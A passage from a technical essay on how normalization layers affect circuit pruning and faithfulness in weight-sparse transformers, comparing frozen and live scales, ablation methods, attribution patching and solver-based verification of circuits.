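With frozen scales, the target loss should not be much lower than the full model's own loss. A loss of 0.15 on a two-way choice requires a gap of about 1.8. In the example, a live circuit can reach that gap with $\cos\phi = 0.91$. A frozen circuit would need 7.3 units in the first channel, which is more than the full model writes. It could reach that only if some of the deleted nodes had been pushing toward the wrong answer.

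Drori's IOI experiments may be close to that limit. The model with 3,072 channels gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on the prompts used for pruning, so its loss on those prompts is at least 0.117. A target loss of 0.15 leaves little room to delete useful nodes.

### The freezing experiment

Freezing adds one run of the unpruned model to each pruning step, to save the scales for that batch. A two-layer model has five normalization layers. The one before the first attention layer takes only embeddings as input, and pruning does not change those, so its live and frozen scales are the same. Freezing can make a difference only in the other four.

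Drori found much larger circuits with frozen scales than with live ones at the same loss. The post shows this as curves and gives no overall ratio. The result fits the explanation based on the final normalization, but the experiment froze the scales in all the normalization layers together. Shrinking the stream also enlarges the inputs to attention heads and neurons, so some of the increase could come from the internal layers. Freezing only the final scale would separate the two effects.

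A larger circuit is not necessarily more faithful. If the ten nodes in the example always carry the same signal, one node with its output multiplied by ten summarizes them fairly, but with frozen scales the circuit would have to include all ten. If the nodes respond to different prompts, however, the single amplified node is a poor substitute for the rest.

Gao and colleagues ran a check that can tell these cases apart, though for a different purpose. In their bracket-counting circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel for nesting depth, and their writes are highly correlated. Replacing layer 3's write with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's write to zero. They concluded that layer 3 was mostly redundant there, removed it from the circuit and rescaled layer 2 to compensate.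 They also warn that rescaling nodes freely can hide superposition, in which one node takes part in several unrelated computations. Live normalization rescales everything that remains without this kind of check.

### Generalization to same-gender prompts

Drori used the IOI task to test whether freezing makes circuits behave more like the full model. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that doesn't match the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

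The full model with 3,072 channels gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with live normalization, using a different random seed each time, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the rule based on the second name.

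With frozen scales, circuits from this model generalized better. In the model with 1,024 channels they generalized worse, which Drori found surprising.

We have some reason to expect freezing to help. The full model is a little less accurate on same-gender prompts (0.81 against 0.89), so it may also get a small amount of evidence from the second name. Live normalization can amplify that small contribution until it is enough for the pruning task on its own. A frozen scale keeps it small, so the circuit has to include the larger contribution from the first name. This does not explain the result for the narrower model, unless the second name contributes more there.

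Drori points to another possible explanation. For each model and task, an automated search called CARBS chose one set of pruning hyperparameters, and all 100 runs used it. The search may have found settings that happened to generalize well in one model and badly in the other. Because the 100 seeds share the same settings, they show how much results vary between seeds but not between settings. As evidence about the effect of freezing, the experiment is therefore closer to one comparison in each model than to a hundred. The two models also differ in sparsity and number of nonzero weights, so the difference in their results may not be due to width. Testing ten hyperparameter settings with ten seeds each would be more informative and require about the same amount of pruning.

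### Failures that freezing may not fix

Drori's post describes several other ways in which pruned circuits differ from the full model, but reports no tests of whether freezing fixes them. The most striking involves a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The real task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method only weakly distinguishes the real task from the nonsense one.

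One reason may be that pruning can choose among so many sets of nodes. A two-layer model with 1,024 channels and four neurons per channel has about 22,500 nodes. A choice of 30 of them carries about 326 bits of information, while assigning one of two answers to each of the ten names in these prompts takes only 10. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. Frozen scales limit how strongly the chosen nodes can affect the output, but pruning can still choose from all the nodes. Rerunning the nonsense task with frozen scales would show whether its circuit grows more than the real task's circuit does.

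Freezing seems more likely to help with missing attention patterns. In the original model, one attention head strongly attends from the last token to the name. Drori found a pronoun circuit that keeps this head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because those value channels are active mostly on names.

However, equal attention weakens the signal. If each word and comma in "when leo ran to the beach," is one token, the name gets a seventh of the attention, and the head writes about a seventh of what it would write if it attended only to the name. Live normalization can compensate for this, but a frozen scale cannot. Pruning with frozen scales should therefore be more likely to keep the queries and keys, which is easy to check.

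Changes in what a node represents are harder to attribute to normalization. In one IOI circuit, a node that is positive on male names in the original model becomes negative on female names in the pruned one, and it is close to zero on all other tokens in both. Dividing by a positive scale cannot cause this change, but deleting an input that adds the same amount on every name could, even with the scales frozen. For example, if the node was at 1 for male names and 0 for female names, removing a contribution of 1 leaves 0 and −1.

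Drori also ranked nodes by how much deleting each one raises the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. Many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no clear meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep activations in their normal range. Some of them may matter because they keep the normalization scale up. Repeating the ranking with frozen scales would identify these, since deleting them would then raise the loss less.

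### Saved scales, a constant or a change to the gradient

A researcher can freeze normalization by saving the scale of every token, by using one constant per layer, or by keeping the live scale in the forward pass and treating it as a constant only when computing gradients. The table applies each option to the four-channel example, with 5 as the per-layer constant.

| Treatment | Gap in the full model | Gap in the pruned model | Do gradients favor shrinking the stream? |
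|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1.0 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Saved for each token | 1.0 | 0.1 | No |
| One constant | 0.8 | 0.08 | No |
| Constant in gradients only | 1.0 | 1.6 | No |

Freezing only in the backward pass is common in interpretability. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) lists several methods that do this, including a recent one for drawing attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. Backward-only freezing suits these methods because they analyze a run of the intact model, whose activations stay the same.

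Freezing the scale only in the backward pass can change which nodes pruning keeps. At the pruned vector (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0), live gradients show the gap falling by 1.92 for each unit that a node adds to the second channel. Training the switches would therefore tend to delete such a node even without a penalty on circuit size. When the gradient treats the scale as constant, adding to the second channel has no effect on the gap, so this tendency disappears. But the forward pass still divides by 0.25, so the amplification remains and the finished circuit is still scored on a gap of 1.6.

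Freezing normalization scales is also unsuitable for training the model itself. Zhang and colleagues studied normalization that divides each query and key by its own root mean square. Ignoring the query's divisor in the gradient raised the test loss of a six-layer model by 0.060 nats per token, although the forward computation was unchanged. For a single token, the gradient error affects only the query's length, which normalization removes. But all tokens share the matrix that produces the queries, so an error from one token can change the direction of another's query. The loss gap disappeared when the model had a learnable scale, so the size of the effect depends on the architecture. Pruning switches are also shared across tokens, so gradient errors could add up there too.

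Because saved scales come from the full model, they can give the circuit information that none of its own nodes computed. Suppose that a channel always holds 2, and that the saved scale is 2 in questions and 4 in statements. After normalization, the channel holds 1 in questions and 0.5 in statements, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.75 activates only in questions. The circuit would then appear to recognize questions by itself, even though it lacks the nodes that made the scales differ. To detect this, one can shuffle the saved scales between prompts at matching positions. If the task loss rises sharply, the circuit depends on information in the scales.

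A constant avoids this problem but is risky inside models that still rely on normalization. The risk is smaller at the final layer, where a constant mainly affects confidence, so one could use saved scales for the internal layers and a constant for the final one.

### Mean ablation and zero ablation

Setting deleted nodes to their average leaves more in the residual stream than setting them to zero, so it should cause less amplification. In the example, suppose the deleted nodes leave an average of 3 in each of the last three channels and the deleted evidence averages zero. The pruned vector is then about (0.4, 3, 3, 3), the scale is 2.6 and the gap is 0.15, close to the frozen result.

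The protection depends on the averages being far from zero, which is less likely when activations are sparse. If a node is nonzero on a fraction $f$ of tokens, then whatever values it takes,

$$(\mathbb{E}[x])^2 \le f\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

Mean ablation therefore keeps at most a fraction $f$ of the node's mean square. In the models of Gao and colleagues, at most a quarter of the values at each location are nonzero, so mean ablation removes at least three-quarters of a typical node's mean square. If a node's positive and negative values average to zero, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

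Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The pronoun task took about 100 nodes with mean ablation, roughly ten times as many as with zero ablation. Drori now thinks mean ablation may have been more faithful. Stronger amplification may partly explain the smaller circuits, but the post includes no test of this. Zero ablation's size advantage may also depend on the setup, since a commenter on the post reports generally finding the opposite.

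Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation even though it can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. They argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That is plausible for a random ablation, but pruning searches through many combinations for the ones that help, and shrinking the residual stream can help systematically.

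The reverse test by Gao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. In the example, deleting the kept node from the full model leaves (3.6, 4, 4, 4) and a gap of 0.92, barely below 1.0. Deleting a circuit that relied on strong amplification would therefore often do little damage. Gao and colleagues found severe damage, which suggests that their circuits supply a large part of the model's evidence. The test is not conclusive, because deleting an early node can also disable many later nodes outside the circuit.

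Gao and colleagues acknowledge a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires being able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text. This would keep the stream close to its usual size, because the replacements are real activations. In early experiments, they found this requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation. Losing the amplification may be one reason, though random replacements also add noise.

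*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead sets each deleted component to the constant that minimizes the loss. In dense models, this gave smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. Under live normalization, the optimization could also favor constants that produce a favorable scale, so freezing the scales would be at least as important with this method.

Choices like this can change how faithful a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* examines three published circuits and finds that their faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers run the ablations. Two of the circuits, including one for IOI, looked much less faithful under a more precise method. Researchers who report a circuit's size should therefore also report the type of ablation and how they handled normalization scales.

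### Refitting the logits

The scale and shift that Gao and colleagues refit on the final logits after pruning can also make up for weak evidence, because a fitted scale can do the same thing as a shrunken stream. If $g$ is the logit gap on a prompt and $\alpha$ is the fitted factor, the loss on a two-way choice is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\alpha g}\right)$$

When $g$ is positive on every prompt, increasing $\alpha$ can make this loss arbitrarily small. The frozen circuit in the example has a gap of only 0.1, but setting $\alpha = 18$ would reduce its loss to 0.15. Refitting the logits after pruning with frozen scales could therefore undo much of what freezing achieved.

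Drori's post does not mention this step. If the replication included it, differences in logit size cannot fully explain why frozen circuits were so much larger, and internal layers become a more likely cause.

Refitting can be reasonable for someone who only wants to know which nodes determine the right answer, not how confident the circuit's predictions are. Deleting many weak but redundant nodes would then be acceptable, and a fitted factor is easier to see than a change hidden in a normalization layer. But the results have to include the factor. With frozen scales, a factor near 1 means that the circuit supplies about the right amount of evidence, and a factor of 18 means that most of it is missing. With live scales, the factor is hard to interpret because normalization may already have done the rescaling.

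### Choosing the ablations at random or adversarially

In a reply to Drori's post, a member of a parameter decomposition project argues that a better choice of ablations makes freezing unnecessary. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It splits a network's weights into simple components so that each input needs only a few of them.

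According to the reply, pruning a large graph can produce almost any result with very few nodes, because the search can delete sets of important nodes whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The proposed remedy is to have an adversarial optimizer choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete and which to leave on, rather than deleting them all. It chooses them to maximize the loss, and the circuit has to work anyway. A milder version chooses the nodes at random.

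The four-channel example shows why this would stop the amplification. The circuit reaches a gap of 1.6 only if everything else is deleted. An adversary can leave the last three channels at their usual 4 while deleting the other nine evidence nodes, so the stream is (0.4, 4, 4, 4). The scale is then 3.5 and the gap is 0.12, about the same as with a frozen scale. Random deletion also helps. If half of the sum of squares stays in the stream, the scale is only 1.4 times too small, compared with 16 times in the original example.

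Unlike freezing, this approach also tests for cancellations unrelated to normalization. But it requires an inner search at every pruning step, while freezing needs only one extra forward pass. An unrestricted adversary can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs, so the project makes the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch.

Live normalization could also give the adversary an unfair advantage. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit write 12 and −12 to the second channel, so they normally cancel. Deleting only the negative one changes (4, 4, 4, 4) to (4, 16, 4, 4), which raises the scale from 4 to 8.7 and reduces the gap from 1.0 to 0.46, even for a circuit that includes all ten evidence nodes. The adversary has weakened a complete circuit by changing the shared scale, which is also how ordinary pruning strengthens an incomplete one.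 Frozen scales would prevent both, so combining them with the adversary may work better than using either alone.

Adversarial ablation has worked in dense models of moderate size. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and measures whether the decomposition still reproduces the model's output under adversarially chosen ablations, which earlier uses of the method had not done. Nobody seems to have applied adversarial ablation to pruning a weight-sparse transformer. A first experiment could compare live and frozen normalization scales under ordinary and adversarial ablation.

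## Testing whether circuits become easier to read

Removing normalization makes some calculations about a model exact and some proofs simpler, but no experiment has shown that it makes circuits smaller or easier to understand. The main measurements come from dense GPT-2 models, where removing normalization made one standard method exact but did not improve another. A study of single weights in sparse models did not vary normalization, so the most important comparison for this question, between weight-sparse transformers with and without normalization, is still missing.

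### Exact direct effects

An attention head affects the output directly, through what it adds to the final residual vector, and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates the direct part. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix and divides by the scale from the original run. The true direct effect (DE) requires removing the head's output and computing the scale again. If $h$ is the final residual vector and $c$ is what the head contributed to it, then with the gain folded away

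$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{W_U c}{r(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{W_U h}{r(h)} - \frac{W_U (h-c)}{r(h-c)}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \left(\frac{1}{r(h)} - \frac{1}{r(h-c)}\right) W_U (h-c)$$

The last factor includes the contributions of all the other components, so the error can be large even if the scale barely changes. This is why the logit in the earlier example fell by only 0.21, when DLA would have predicted a drop of 0.5.

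Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Normalization removed | 0% | 0% to 0% |

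The intervals for the first two versions overlap heavily, so fine-tuning may not have made the error worse. The zero follows from the formula, because the bracket is zero for every component when $r$ is constant, even in a model with random weights. The 49% is the informative number because it measures how inaccurate a common approximation is in an ordinary model.

Getting the exact direct effect of one node doesn't require removing normalization, however. In a weight-sparse model, each write node adds to a single channel. If a node writes $u$ to channel $j$, deleting it changes the final scale from $r$ to $r'$, where

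$$r'^2 = r^2 - \frac{u\,(2h_j - u)}{d}$$

The correction takes a few arithmetic operations per node. Unlike the correction, removing normalization makes it possible to sum the effects of different nodes. Suppose the final vector is (4, 4, 0, 0), two nodes each write 2 to the first channel, and the normalized value of this channel is the logit.

| | Live scale | Fixed scale of 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
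| DLA for each node | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Drop in the logit after deleting one node | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Drop in the logit after deleting both | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With a live scale, the DLA values add up to the full logit but overstate the effect of deleting one node. The true single-node effects add up to only 1.04. With a fixed scale, one set of numbers gives the effect of each node and of any combination. This would be useful for checking a circuit, because the nodes outside it must together account for whatever the circuit leaves out. However, these numbers cover only direct effects on the logits, and most nodes in a circuit act through later layers.

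### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters for a behavior. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt that produces the right answer and on a corrupted one that does not, copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how far the output moves. Each activation needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once from a gradient:

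$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\mathrm{corr}}) \cdot (a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{corr}})$$

Here $f$ is the output measure and $a$ is the activation. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it is accurate only if the output responds roughly linearly to the change in $a$.

The earlier four-channel example showed that normalization's derivative can give an inaccurate estimate of the effect of a large change, so there was good reason to expect normalization to be a major source of error.

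Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate, using 480 indirect object identification prompts. They patched the whole residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work badly in models with LayerNorm. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the fine-tuned control, so a positive difference would mean that removal helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the 12 layers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.024, so the result is compatible with no change or a slight worsening.

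In a post about the work, Baroni and colleagues conclude that nonlinearities elsewhere, such as the softmax in attention and the MLP layers, must be the main limit. An example shows how large the softmax error can be, which removing normalization cannot correct. Suppose a head chooses between two names, and the right name's attention score is 4 below the other's in the corrupted run and 4 above it in the clean run. The head's attention to the right name rises from 0.02 to 0.98, but the gradient in the corrupted run predicts a rise of only 0.14.

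The experiment covers one task in one model, and replacing an entire residual vector is a large change. Patching a single node of a sparse model usually changes less, so both the normalization error and the softmax error should be smaller. Sparse models also have a nonlinearity that GPT-2 lacks: they keep only the largest quarter of the values, so a small change can switch a channel off entirely. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits by learning on-off switches for nodes than by ranking nodes by gradient attribution. The GPT-2 result gives little reason to think that removing normalization would close that gap.

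### An altered model as a stand-in for the original

Removing normalization also changes the model that researchers want to study. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, an attention head in layer 3 no longer makes the first token's residual vector far longer than the others. This seems to make analysis easier, since the first token no longer needs separate treatment, but it also means that the models with and without normalization handle that token differently.

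The share of attention sinks, the heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention, changed less than the length of the vector. Baroni and colleagues found that it fell from 55.3% to 45.3% of heads, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. This is a drop of less than a fifth, while the vector became about seven times shorter. Evidently, either most of the sinks don't need the unusual length, or the heads learned another way to detect the first token during fine-tuning.

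This makes it hard to guess which findings carry over to the original models. For example, the weights of GPT-2 Medium's confidence neurons don't show that removing normalization disabled them. Baroni and colleagues offer their models as proxies for the originals but advise caution because the similarity is not exact. A claim about the original GPT-2 should therefore be confirmed with at least one ablation in that model.

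The problem is smaller for a model trained to be interpretable. If a weight-sparse transformer without normalization has clear circuits, those circuits are worth studying whether or not its predecessor had the same ones. But a difference between the two models' circuits matters to anyone who wants to reuse published circuits or use bridges to explain a dense model with a sparse one.

The bracket-counting circuit would be a good test case. The learned threshold in its second head is a built-in attention sink, a constant score that the scores of real tokens must exceed. Suppose normalization is fixed and the inputs to a query and a key are both 20% larger than before. Ignoring biases, the query-key product grows by 44% while the sink stays the same, so the head could start to respond to flat lists. Further training might correct this by adjusting the sink, which would change the circuit's threshold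 but not its diagram.

### What a solver can prove

Ablations test a circuit on examples. A stricter method is to translate the circuit into arithmetic constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. If the constraints describe the circuit making a mistake, a proof that they have no solution rules out mistakes on all the inputs covered. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani used this method to check four properties:

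- The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program on every listed prompt.
- Changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task do not change the answer.
- Deleting any edge of the circuit changes the answer on at least one prompt.
- Changing every channel of the final residual vector by up to $\epsilon$ does not change the answer.

Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters, trained to choose the right closing quote or bracket, with 128 possible inputs for each task. The model used BandNorm, the LayerNorm replacement designed to suit solvers, and its circuits passed all four checks. But when Somani trained a matching model again, the fourth check returned "unknown" for both tasks, even with $\epsilon$ reduced from 0.01 to 0.001.

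BandNorm consists of many linear pieces, and the proof works only if the allowed changes stay within one piece. They crossed into another piece for exactly half of the inputs. Somani found no input on which the answer changed, so "unknown" describes a limit of the proof, not a fault in the circuit. A model retrained without normalization passed at every $\epsilon$ tried.

The fourth check is simple without a final normalization layer. Let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the unembedding weights of the chosen token and a competitor, and let $m$ be the gap between their logits. The worst change within the limit reduces the gap by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, so the answer is safe if

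$$m > \epsilon\,\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$$

For example, if the weights differ by (2, −1, 0, 0) and the gap is 0.06, the answer holds for any $\epsilon$ below 0.02.

A final RMSNorm layer would not have caused the "unknown" results, however, because its scale cannot change the order of the logits unless the model also has a bigram table. The formula therefore works with $h$ taken before the division. This part of Somani's result is an argument against BandNorm and has little bearing on the drawbacks of keeping a final RMSNorm.

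Removing normalization also reduced the number of constraints for the same five-edge quote circuit by 42%, from about 113,000 per edge with BandNorm to 66,000. Replacing the attention scores with simple programs brought the number down to 31,000, but for a circuit that Somani had extracted separately. No such figure exists for RMSNorm or LayerNorm. Both are harder for a solver than BandNorm, so removing them could save more. However, the "unknown" results and the successful proofs without normalization come from single training runs.

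### A verified circuit that had to be built

At the scale of GPT-2 Small, removing normalization did not make exact circuits easy to find. Somani removed all 25 LayerNorms from the sparsemax model, then chose each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The final quote circuit was much smaller, with 17 edges, and was right on 511 of 512 prompts.

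These edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, so their number is not comparable with the 9 individual weights in Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit. Still, the bracket result weakens the case that normalization is what spreads a behavior across a dense model. This model had no normalization left, and the behavior was still spread across all its heads.

Somani then built a circuit that could be verified:

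1. Short programs replaced the queries and keys of two attention heads. The programs choose which tokens to attend to from the tokens' identities and positions.
2. Somani froze all the other parameters and trained only the value and output matrices of these two heads.
3. A new extraction dropped one of the heads. The remaining circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to the other head, and from the head to the logits.
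4. All four properties held on 1,280 prompts, with $\epsilon$ at 0.01. The check took 67 seconds.

The proof applies to this constructed and calibrated model and does not show that the unmodified model closes quotes with three edges. There is direct evidence that the unmodified model has other ways to do so. When Somani deleted both heads before any replacement, it still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The prompts include those used to build the circuit, so the result does not establish how the model behaves on new text, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the set. Perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 24.7 to 25.6.

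Normalization was only one of the obstacles. For a single prompt, a live normalization scale is just a number, but computing it takes a square root, which usually rules out the exact fractions that Somani's final check relies on. Attention was harder because it multiplies queries by keys, which is nonlinear, so Somani had to replace the heads as well.

The result may be more useful for weight-sparse models than for dense ones. The three-edge circuit has the same outline as the quote-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found. A sparse model already contains a small circuit of this kind, so it might be possible to verify it as found.

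### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim provide the broadest measurement of how readable sparse models are. For each weight in a sample from the MLP layers, they have a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of where deleting the weight matters, as short Python functions. A description might be true of all tokens that are digits, for example. They score it in two ways:

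1. Restore the weight only where the description is true. A good description recovers most of the lost performance.
2. Restore the weight only where the description is false. A good description recovers very little.

Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the description is true lowers the loss by 0.0009, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss by 0.0001, the recovery elsewhere is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the recovery elsewhere, which is 0.9 in this example, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The description must also be false for at least half of all tokens, because a description that is always true would recover the full increase and score 1.

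The pass rates above, 17–35% in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones, come from a single test on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each description on ten separate samples and counted only weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Normalization | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | RMSNorm | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Probably RMSNorm | 17.2% | 9.6% |
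| Drori, dense | Probably RMSNorm | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | LayerNorm | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test lowers every rate but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do not report how the models were normalized. Gao and colleagues describe using RMSNorm, and Drori copied their training code almost exactly. Pythia uses LayerNorm. If Drori's two models both use RMSNorm, normalization cannot explain the difference between 9.6% and 1.5%. The rates show that many weights are readable despite a shared scale, but not whether more would be readable without one, because every model in the study uses normalization.

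One could test part of this without training a new model, by repeating the measurement with normalization scales saved from the intact model. This would remove the part of each weight's effect that comes from changing later normalization scales. The improvement would probably be small, except for weights that write to dominant channels.

Such a comparison would need to keep the rest of the procedure the same. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, and the kind of description matters too. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The standard error of the 15.0% rate is 1.7 points, so with two independent samples of that size, a difference below about 5 points could be due to chance. Testing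 the same weights under both treatments would make smaller differences detectable.

### Measurements for a fair comparison

In a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a reader asked what Drori's normalization results would look like in models trained without normalization. Answering this requires at least two versions of the same weight-sparse model, one that keeps live RMSNorm and one without its internal normalization layers. The versions need the same number of nonzero weights and the same training text, and each needs to be trained with several random seeds. Three measurements would then show whether removing the layers had helped.

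The first thing to measure is loss on ordinary text, because a model can have simpler circuits just by being worse at prediction. Gao and colleagues found that lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, makes circuits smaller and prediction worse, so a comparison of only two models is hard to interpret. If the version without normalization had circuits 10% smaller and a loss 2% higher, training the normal version with fewer nonzero weights might have achieved the same result. Training both versions at several values of L0 gives a curve of circuit size against loss for each, and removing normalization helps only if it produces the lower curve.

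Circuit size has to be measured with frozen normalization scales. Live normalization lets a pruned circuit amplify weak evidence, which makes circuits in the normal version look small, and a model without internal normalization has less opportunity to do this. For example, a task might need 40 edges in the normal version with live scales, 120 with frozen scales, and 100 in the version without internal normalization. Removal would then seem to make the circuit two and a half times as large if the normal version were measured with live scales, but slightly smaller if it were measured with frozen ones. If both versions keep their final normalization, its scale should be frozen in both. Both should also have the same type of ablation, target loss and amount of pruning tuning, and neither should have its logits refitted afterwards.

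The third measurement is how often a circuit and its full model give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, on prompts not used in pruning. It should be averaged over several pruning settings as well as seeds. The prompts should separate different ways of doing the task, as same-gender names did for Drori. In the bracket-counting task, for example, Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested, and the full model did wrongly close such a list with two brackets. Accuracy would be the wrong score here because it would give a higher score to a circuit that closed the list correctly, even though the full model does not.
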